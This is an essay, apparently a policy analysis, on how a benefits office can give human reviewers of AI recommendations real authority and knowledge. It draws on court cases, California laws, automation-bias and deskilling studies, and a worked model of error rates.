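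Two of the policy's exclusions matter for a benefits office. Where the law permits, the office may grant or continue a benefit without review if the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant, which a reduced award is not. This saves time where a mistake seems least harmful, though an award made in error can still harm the claimant if the office later demands the money back. The policy also excludes internal research and summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation, so an AI summary needs no review of its own, even if it leaves out the doctor's letter.

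### Whoever signs the work

Medical journals and programmers put the duty on the person who submits the work. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, has said that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including any part they produced with AI. They must disclose that they used AI and should check its output carefully, since it can sound confident but be wrong or biased.

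To qualify as an author, a person must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. They do not need a degree or a licence. An author can refuse to approve the paper, but the editor has the power to keep it out of the journal.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have a similar rule for code written with AI. Every contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. An AI tool may not add that line and is named in a separate one. The human who submits the code must review everything the tool generated, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

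The kernel developers also separate reviewing code from being responsible for it, which is the submitter's duty. Someone else who examines a contribution can add a "Reviewed-by" line, which records that they did a technical review and think the code is sound, but expressly does not guarantee that it will work. The maintainer of that part of the kernel then decides whether to accept the contribution.

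A signature puts a name on every item, which neither a Chief AI Officer nor an assistant deputy minister can do. But it is weak evidence of competence, because anyone can submit a paper or a piece of code. The signer also wants the work to be accepted, which makes them a poor judge of it. These weaknesses are tolerable for journals and the kernel because an editor or maintainer can reject the work before it reaches the public. A benefits office has no such check. Once an official signs a refusal, the letter goes out, and the next person with the power to reject it may be the one who hears the appeal. If the office copied only the signing rule, an official would be answerable for each mistake, but the office would still need to give someone the job of catching mistakes before letters go out.

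### Rewriting the clause

The benefits office needs something from each approach: a senior official who provides the resources, a reviewer who knows the field, and a name on every file. It also has to add what most of these policies omit, which is time. Its clause could read:

> When an AI system has made a recommendation on a disability claim, the benefits official named on the file must review the claim and the recommendation before the office decides. The official must have passed the office's assessment in disability benefit law and medical evidence. Within the past year, they must also have completed training on this system and its known errors. The official may accept, change or reject the recommendation, or request more evidence, without a manager's approval. If they cannot judge the medical evidence, they must consult the office's medical adviser before deciding. The office must allow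 at least 30 minutes for each review and must not set targets for agreement with the system. The official must record what evidence they read, what they decided and why they accepted or overrode the recommendation. The head of claims must provide the training and the time, and must suspend use of the system if the office cannot provide them.

The clause covers awards as well as refusals, so it is stricter than Anthropic's policy. A UK office has good reason to cover awards, because the ICO's draft criteria apply to favourable decisions too, and an unreviewed award based on someone's medical history would be a solely automated decision using health data.

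The official must give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it. If reasons were required only for overrides, agreeing would be quicker, which would give busy officials a reason to agree. The file must name the person who did the review, so a colleague covering an absence must sign in their own name and meet the same conditions.

The 30-minute figure is a placeholder. The office should time experienced officials as they carefully read real files, and set the figure from that. It should then work out how many staff the reviews require before adopting the policy. At 30 minutes each, 400 claims a week require 200 hours of review, which would occupy between five and six officials working 37 hours a week and doing nothing else. If the office has only two, it needs to hire more people or put fewer claims through the system.

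## Authority to change the decision

The benefits office's new clause lets the official change or reject a recommendation without a manager's approval. That power depends on three conditions, and the clause alone cannot guarantee any of them. The law must allow this official to decide claims. The office's rules and software must let the official enter a different outcome. The official must also be free in practice to disagree with the system without getting a worse appraisal, being paid less or losing the job.

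A reviewer can have one layer of authority and lack the others. An experienced official with full legal power may have software that cannot record a different outcome. A temp using an official's login can click "award" without any legal power to award a benefit. The office's medical adviser is free to disagree but cannot decide the claim, either legally or in the software.

### Legal power

A public official's power to decide usually comes from a statute, which gives it to a minister or the head of an agency. That person cannot read every claim, but generally may not delegate the power unless the statute allows it, expressly or by implication. Benefits and tax laws usually do, and British courts also accept that civil servants may act in their minister's name. An office should still be able to trace each official's power from the statute to the official's post, including any limit on the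 type of claim or the amount of money. A decision that exceeds the limit may be invalid even if it is sensible.

The same rule applies to software. An office that buys a computer still needs a statute that allows the computer to make decisions. In Britain, for example, the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefits decisions.

Public law also restricts how an office may guide its officials. If a statute gives an official a choice, the official has to make that choice in each case. The office may have a policy, to treat similar people alike, but the official must remain willing to consider reasons to depart from it. Lawyers call a failure to do this "fettering" discretion. For example, a statute might say that officials "may" make payments from a hardship fund, while the office instructs them to refuse everyone whom the system scores below 40. An official who refuses an applicant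 with a score of 38 without reading the application has applied the threshold instead of making the choice that the statute requires.

The rule matters less for the woman's disability claim, because the official has no discretion to refuse the benefit if she meets the legal conditions. But the official must still judge whether she meets them, and a court could object that the official adopted the system's answer and ignored the doctor's letter.

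### The letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of Australian tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. The statute gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

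The officer had the legal power to cancel the whole interest charge, but he wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve anything above $75,000. He meant to give Pintarich until 30 January 2015 to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He entered some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter that he never read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

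Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make another. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia rejected his appeal by two judges to one. All three thought that the natural reading of the letter was that it settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel the interest.

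Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs it without checking, missing a mistake in the typed copy. Nobody would doubt that such a letter counts. He said the expectation that a decision involves human thought was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies now automate so much.

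The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*), so the majority's test stood. *Deliberation and automation*, a journal article on the case, argues for a more flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

Kerr's position seems fairer to people who rely on official letters. Under the majority's test, Pintarich was worse off because the officer had not read the letter. But if an Australian official sent a refusal without considering the claim, the same test could help the claimant, who might argue that no decision had been made and that the office still owed one. The court did not decide that point, and the argument would be weaker under a statute that lets a computer decide.

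### Permission and the means to use it

The Hobart officer had the first layer of authority without knowing it, and he lacked part of the second. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*, the system did not let him change the letter's text or its interest figure. If he had read the letter and spotted the mistake, he would have had to stop it or write another one outside the system.

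A "reject" button gives a benefits official only some of the means to change a decision. Suppose the system recommends a reduced award and the official thinks the claimant should get the full amount. The official needs to be able to enter that amount, correct the medical code behind the recommendation, ask the claimant's doctor for more evidence and hold the decision letter until the doctor replies. The official also needs to see the letter before it goes out, because the template could state the wrong decision even after the official has corrected it.

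Officials also need to know what they are allowed to decide. An official who wrongly believes that a manager must approve large awards will act as if the rule existed. The office could show the official's actual limits on the screen where they decide the claim. This would cost little and would probably have helped in Hobart.

### Freedom to disagree

Poland introduced a profiling tool in its job centres in 2014. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how clerks interviewed unemployed people at a computer and the software sorted each person into one of three profiles. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a German institute for internet research. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

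A mistake could harm the person concerned. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile, which in practice reduced their chances of assistance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that profiling also deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. That made the clerk's power to correct the result more important.

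Clerks could change the result but rarely did. General satisfaction with the tool is an unlikely explanation. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, though individual clerks may have thought differently. HIIG points to the rules, which made it difficult to change a person's category. When changing a result takes effort, a busy clerk may leave it alone even without any threat from a manager. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

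Plaintiffs in the American litigation over nH Predict allege much more direct pressure. The tool compares a nursing home patient with a database of six million others and predicts, among other things, how long the patient will stay. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses it for people in Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide public health insurance for older Americans.

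Formally, the staff have considerable authority. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve further care. They refer doubtful cases to medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff who can refuse coverage. A coordinator could therefore let a patient stay past the predicted date without asking anyone.

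Reporters at the health news site STAT found that naviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days an algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to less than 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physicians deferred to the algorithm. Patients' families allege in a lawsuit that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the predictions, as Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports.

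A 1% target would leave almost no room for judgement. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the company instead measured the average across 20 such patients, a coordinator would have four extra days to divide among them. Giving one patient another week would miss the target unless another patient went home earlier than predicted.

The harm from such a target also depends on how often the predictions are wrong. The families put the error rate at 90%, but they base this on denials that were reversed after a challenge, and they say only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 90% figure cannot establish how accurate the tool is overall.

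UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says that medical directors judge each case individually without relying on the tool. It also says that coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, but set those dates using their own clinical judgement. Even on this account, the prediction can influence when a patient's coverage comes into question.

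No court has decided who is right. The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge found that federal law barred most of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The remaining dispute is whether the insurer kept a promise in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

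The evidence on pressure may come out before a trial. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected a wider request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were arguing over whether the company could add a new defence so late. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which it expects the case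 to be ready for trial.

### Designing the override

An office can discourage overrides without punishing them. The simplest way is to require a manager's approval only for overrides. The official can then agree with the system in one click, but must defend any disagreement to a manager and wait for approval.

It is better to link approval to what is at stake. The benefits office could require a second signature on every refusal, whatever the system recommended. An official could then override a recommended refusal and award the benefit alone. UnitedHealth describes a similar arrangement, in which a coordinator can approve care but only a physician can deny it. However, refusals would take longer, and officials may award some benefits in error to avoid the extra step. The second person must also be willing to disagree with the system. If STAT's account of naviHealth's physicians is right,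 sending cases to them achieved little.

The office's clause already requires written reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it. But an official who agrees 50 times a week may soon paste the same sentence into every file. The office could instead require the official to name the piece of evidence that mattered most and where it appears in the file. "Doctor's letter, page 2, cannot stand for ten minutes" takes a few seconds to write, and is hard to write without opening the letter. If this takes too long, the office could require reasons for every refusal and for a random sample of awards. Either way, the amount of writing would not depend on whether the official agreed with the system.

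The clause already bans targets for agreement, and a quota of overrides would be no better, because officials would have to reverse some correct recommendations to meet it. A target for speed can also penalise disagreement. If agreeing takes 15 minutes and overriding takes 45, an official could agree with two more recommendations in the extra time each override takes. The office could give more credit for claims that need more work, or stop setting individual speed targets. To judge quality, it could have a second official decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. Someone senior could then look at why any of the decisions differ.

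The official should pass a claim on if it exceeds their legal power or if they cannot judge the medical evidence even with advice. Disagreeing with the system is not enough, since an official who escalates every disagreement is not using the power to override. If the official notices the same error in several files, they should correct the claims they have and report the pattern to whoever monitors the system. Gaube and colleagues count flagging and escalating cases as forms of intervention, alongside correcting an output, and they list communication channels between front-line and senior staff among the organisational requirements for oversight. While an escalated claim is waiting, the office should not send the refusal, and if the claimant already receives the benefit, it should normally keep paying her.

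### The case against wide discretion

Officials who can depart from the system will not all do so in the same cases. One may award the benefit to a woman with chronic fatigue while a colleague refuses someone with nearly identical evidence. Some may be more generous to claimants who write well or who remind them of their own relatives. A system that applies one rule to everyone at least avoids these differences, and an office that has spent years trying to reduce them might reasonably hesitate to bring them back. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, especially when the controls on it are insufficient.

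This is a good reason to supervise discretion but a weaker reason to remove it, because a system can also make the same mistake for everyone. If it underrates fatigue conditions, it will consistently refuse too many claimants with chronic fatigue. An official with the power to override it can at least correct its mistakes in the claims they see.

Officials' overrides can also be easier to examine than their private judgements used to be. The office can record the recommendation, the final outcome, the official's name and the reason. It can then check whether some officials override far more often than others, or whether they overturn recommended refusals more often for men than for women with similar evidence. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, software records diagnoses for audit and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. A head of claims could have officials' decisions audited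 in a similar way.

An audit cannot reliably detect bias in an official who overrides only five recommendations a month, so the office would need to combine several months of records or compare whole teams. The auditor must also review the recommendations an official accepted, because an official can show bias by accepting a harsh recommendation for one claimant and questioning it for another. If the auditor examined only overrides, officials would again have a reason to avoid overriding.

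If the audit finds real inconsistency, the office can give its officials guidance and examples, which might explain what evidence normally shows that fatigue prevents someone from working. The guidance must leave room for unusual cases, and the rule against fettering discretion requires this for discretionary payments. An official who departs from the guidance for a good reason and records that reason should not receive a worse appraisal for it.

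## Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the system

An official who is free to override the system still has to notice when it is wrong. An official who knows the subject can see that a recommendation does not fit the woman's case. The official also needs to know which kinds of cases the system handles badly, in order to recognize that hers is one of them even when the recommendation looks reasonable.

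### What each kind of knowledge reveals

Suppose the system recommends refusing the claim because the woman wrote on her form that she walked to the shops on Monday. But her doctor wrote in a letter that she spent Tuesday and Wednesday in bed. An official who knows about chronic fatigue will recognise the pattern, because people with the condition often get worse a day or more after exertion. If the benefit depends on whether a claimant can do something repeatedly, an official who knows the rules will also see that one walk proves little. Someone who had only taken the course on the software would find nothing wrong, because the system read the form correctly.

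Suppose the system builds a timeline from the doctor's letters and reads dates in the American order. Her doctor described a severe relapse in a letter dated 04/09, meaning 4 September, and the system files it under 9 April. Another letter, dated 15/06, says she is improving, and the system files it correctly because there is no fifteenth month. The official sees a timeline in which she was very ill in April and better by June, so the system recommends a refusal. In fact she was better in June and relapsed in September.

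Medical knowledge is little help in catching this error, because plenty of patients are ill in April and better in June. An official who compared every date with the original letter would find the mistake, but would have no medical reason to make the comparison. An official who knows that the software confuses the day and month on letters dated in the first twelve days of a month would check this date straight away.

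The official's knowledge of the system should cover which documents it reads, what a score of 38 means, what kinds of claims the office tested it on and which mistakes colleagues have already found. This is more useful than knowing how a neural network works, which the official does not need to know. An official who learns in a general course on AI that language models sometimes invent facts has a good reason to be careful, but still won't know which of the day's claims need the most care.

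Gaube and colleagues expect different people to hold the two kinds of knowledge. Domain experts evaluate outputs using what they know of the field, while developers monitor technical performance against benchmarks. This division makes sense for a system as a whole, but the developer isn't there when the official opens the woman's claim. The office therefore has to pass on the developer's findings in a usable form, such as a one-page list of known errors that opens beside the file. The medical adviser should have the list too.

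### Laws that require a professional

The general laws on automated decisions mostly require reviewers to know the system and barely mention knowledge of the subject. Several American health laws instead require a licensed professional and don't mention knowledge of the software.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) assigns the decision on medical necessity to a licensed physician or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" in the request.

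It is unclear whether the competence condition also covers physicians. It directly follows the mention of other professionals, so it can be read as applying only to them. On that narrow reading, any licensed physician qualifies, and a dermatologist could deny a request for heart surgery. The broader reading, under which every reviewer must be competent in the issue at hand, fits the purpose of the law better and is safer for an insurer to follow.

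California already used this competence test for insurers' refusals before SB 1120. The new law added that, when the insurer uses AI, the professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal, so the provider can call and ask about that person's specialty.

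SB 1120 requires the insurer to review the software's performance periodically, but it does not require anyone to tell the reviewing physician the results. A physician could meet every condition and still not know that the software often misses a particular complication.

AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. The only qualification it requires is a licence. When AI informs a patient's care, the organisation must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The provider must act within their scope of practice, which is the work their licence permits. California gives physicians a general licence, so this condition would not stop the dermatologist from treating a heart patient.

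The words "retains the ability" are also weak, because a hospital could comply even if its doctors accepted every recommendation, provided they could have refused. The April draft was stricter. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it would have banned clinical decisions based solely on the system's output and required hospitals to ensure that a professional actually exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The final law still bars AI from independently performing a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or directing unlicensed staff in performing one.

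On the same day, Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, which came closer to addressing knowledge of the system than either of the laws he signed. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* describes a duty to give certain information in writing to anyone who uses a clinical decision support system or sees its outputs. The notice would also have told direct-care staff that they may override the system. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that hospitals could not have taken action against a worker even if a patient was harmed. That seems to overstate at least the version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarised in May. That version barred retaliation based solely on a worker overriding or relying on the system, and workers still had to meet the standard of care.

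Other states also rely on the licence. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas's SB 1188, from 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence if they review the records the AI creates. Neither law requires the professional to be competent in the patient's particular condition.

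A licence requirement is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a licence in a minute, while competence in "the specific clinical issues" is open to dispute in every case. A licensed professional also has a licence to lose. But a licence shows that someone once passed an examination in medicine, and legislators who rely on it assume that such a person will notice bad advice from a machine.

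### Whether experts catch wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch and colleagues, tested that assumption on 27 radiologists, of whom 11 were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and five very experienced. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

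When the suggestion was correct, each group gave the right rating about 80% of the time. For the 12 wrong suggestions each radiologist saw, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group was still wrong more than half the time. That group had only five people, so the 46% is a rough figure. The setting was also artificial. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is more than anyone would accept from a real product, and no patient was waiting for the result. It is hard to say whether radiologists would do better or worse in practice. They might take more care over a real patient, but they might also stop looking for errors that turn up only once a month.

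Training in AI is the other obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians it recruited had already completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group recommendations without errors, and planted clinically significant errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

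About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who received sound recommendations scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The comparison group had good advice, and some of its members may have scored well because ChatGPT gave them the answer. Without a group that worked unaided, the trial cannot show how much of the 14-point difference came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, even though they were free to ignore ChatGPT.

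A successor from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, assumes the problem exists and tests a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases, and randomly assigned some of them to a two-part nudge that included an anchoring cue. Because every participant was trained, the trial can measure what the nudge adds to training but not the effect of the training itself. An earlier companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained physicians, 60 in all. Testing whether such training works would require training a randomly chosen half of a group and then giving everyone the same faulty advice.

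This evidence has a further gap because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The errors did not follow the error patterns of any real system, so no course on the system could have taught the participants where to look. They could catch a mistake only through general caution and their own medical knowledge. A radiologist who knew that a real product performed poorly on dense breast tissue might catch more of its errors than these participants did. The experiments therefore provide quite a lot of evidence about the limits of expertise and general AI training, but almost none about the specific system knowledge that would have let a reviewer catch the misfiled letter.

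Still, an expert does not seem to be a sufficient check. If the benefits office replaced its official with a doctor, it would probably miss fewer faulty recommendations, but it should expect to miss many. There is reason for slightly more optimism because the official can compare the recommendation with written evidence. A letter that says "cannot stand for ten minutes" contradicts a refusal more plainly than a faint shadow contradicts a suggested rating, but this helps only if the official reads the letter before accepting the recommendation.

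### Whether clinicians lose skill

A reviewer who is competent when the system is introduced may not stay competent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors' unaided work once they regularly use AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and doctors with a higher share prevent more cancers.

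Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies at the end of 2021, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

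Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points and persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The detection rate fell for most of the doctors and rose for only four.

The result is worrying, but the study was observational and a lot else changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and high scores tend to drop back towards the average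 whether or not AI is involved. Some measures did not change, and the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate as before.

The examinations with AI also raise doubts about whether the doctors lost skill. With the tool, they found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is higher than the 22.4% without it but lower than their unaided rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, both rates would fall without anyone losing skill.

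The speed of the change also raises doubt about whether the doctors lost skill. The researchers argue that the passage of time did not distort their results because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. This is reasonable, but it also makes it less likely that AI eroded those skills in that time. If the effect is real, the doctors probably still knew how to find an adenoma but searched less carefully because they had grown used to a tool that marked growths for them. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused when they work without AI.

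Outside experts were cautious too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues accepted the finding but did not share the alarm about it. They describe the decline as "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and turn their attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori answered that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that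 proper trials should now test it.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these changes was statistically significant. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse.

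The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. Their measure also excludes small polyps, which a less attentive doctor might miss first, and their result is too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were between 24% lower and 12% higher after AI than before it. The Polish estimate was between 11% and 47% lower, so the two ranges overlap.

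*Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, which it treats as an early signal. That is too little evidence to tell a benefits office that AI will make its officials forget how to judge a claim. But the office would find it hard to notice if their skill did decline, because an official who always works with the system never shows what they can do without it.

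### Keeping reviewers qualified

The benefits office's clause requires officials to train on the system every year but to pass the assessment in benefit law and medical evidence only once, so nobody checks later whether they still know the field. The colonoscopy evidence is weak, but it suggests that both the training and the assessment should be regular.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI switched off and separately audit performance with and without it. The office could similarly withhold the recommendation on one claim in ten. With 400 claims a week, that would be 40 unaided decisions, or about seven for each of six officials. A second official could then independently decide a sample of the same claims to show how often the two agree.

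The office should not expect to assess individual officials quickly. The Polish study needed 1,443 examinations to detect a six-point drop across 19 doctors, and still could not measure each doctor reliably. At 40 claims a week, the office would need about 36 weeks to collect that many decisions. It could use the results to judge the team as a whole, and talk to an individual official only when that official's errors are obvious.

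Unaided work also prepares officials to decide claims when the system is down. The head of claims must suspend the system when time or training runs short, but this is hard to do if nobody can decide a claim without a recommendation. Officials who do seven unaided claims a week could take over the rest, though slowly.

New officials raise a different problem, since they may never learn to judge a claim without AI. The evidence from medicine is somewhat reassuring. The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while they used AI, 39.5% against 31.9%, and showed no significant loss afterwards, although some did very few examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but they studied only six people. Levartovsky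 and Kopylov, in another reply to the Polish study, still want trainees to have regular sessions without AI and structured assessments of their competence.

The office could reasonably do the same and have new officials decide their first few weeks of claims without recommendations. This would take few resources, and the office would learn whether they can do the job before asking them to check a machine that does it. After that, training should include practice on real mistakes. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then do an exercise with a chatbot. The office's own files, starting with the letter dated 04/09, are better training material than a lecture.

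Knowledge of the system goes out of date faster than medical knowledge, and not on an annual schedule. When DWP replaced its spelling-based matching tool with a language model, the advice to watch for conditions with similar spellings immediately became much less useful. An official trained eleven months earlier would still have met the clause's requirement while looking for the wrong mistakes. The office should therefore repeat the training whenever the supplier changes the system significantly, and update the list of known errors whenever someone finds a new one. It should also remove errors the supplier has fixed, or officials will spend their 30 minutes checking dates that are now correct.

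## Why authority and knowledge are both needed

To correct a wrong output, a reviewer has to spot it and be able to change the outcome. Suppose two officials handle the woman's claim on different days. The first notices that the software has misread the date of her relapse but can't enter an award on their screen, so the refusal goes out. The second can award the benefit but doesn't notice the wrong date, so the claim is refused again.

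This argument also has a moral version. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and could be expected to know. It would be unfair to blame the first official for the refusal, and whether the second is to blame depends on whether that official should have checked the date.

### A thousand claims

Invented numbers make the practical argument easier to follow. Suppose the office reviews 1,000 claims, and the system's recommendation is wrong in 50 of them and right in the other 950. A reviewer can correct some of the 50 errors, but can also object to a right recommendation and turn a correct outcome into a wrong one.

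> Errors corrected = wrong outputs × chance of spotting the error × chance of changing the outcome
>
> Errors added = right outputs × chance of a false alarm × chance of changing the outcome

The net gain from review is the errors corrected minus the errors added.

| Reviewer has | Wrong outputs spotted | False alarms | Objections acted on | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
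| Knowledge and authority | 80% | 2% | All | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| Knowledge, little authority | 80% | 2% | 1 in 10 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Authority, little knowledge | 20% | 4% | All | 10 | 38 | −28 |
| Little of either | 20% | 4% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 3.8 | −2.8 |

With reviewers who have both authority and knowledge, the office ends up with 29 wrong outcomes, compared with 50 without review. With reviewers who have knowledge but little authority, it pays for 1,000 reviews and avoids about two mistakes. With reviewers who have authority but little knowledge, wrong outcomes rise to 78, because even a 4% false-alarm rate adds many errors when it applies to the 950 claims that were initially decided correctly.

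A reviewer who knows little does less damage with little authority than with full authority. Greater authority makes a reviewer's objections more likely to change the outcome, which increases the errors corrected and the errors added in the same proportion. Whether the changes are an improvement overall depends on the reviewer's knowledge. If managers ignore reviewers' objections, the office should check whether the objections are sound before giving the reviewers more power.

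When a system produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one, reviewers reduce errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong output as to a right one. The knowledgeable official meets this threshold, being 40 times as likely, but the other official is only five times as likely and does not. The threshold rises as the system improves. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, the threshold would be 99, and the knowledgeable official would correct 8 errors but add about 20. An equally skilled official could therefore reduce errors with the old system and increase them with a more accurate replacement.

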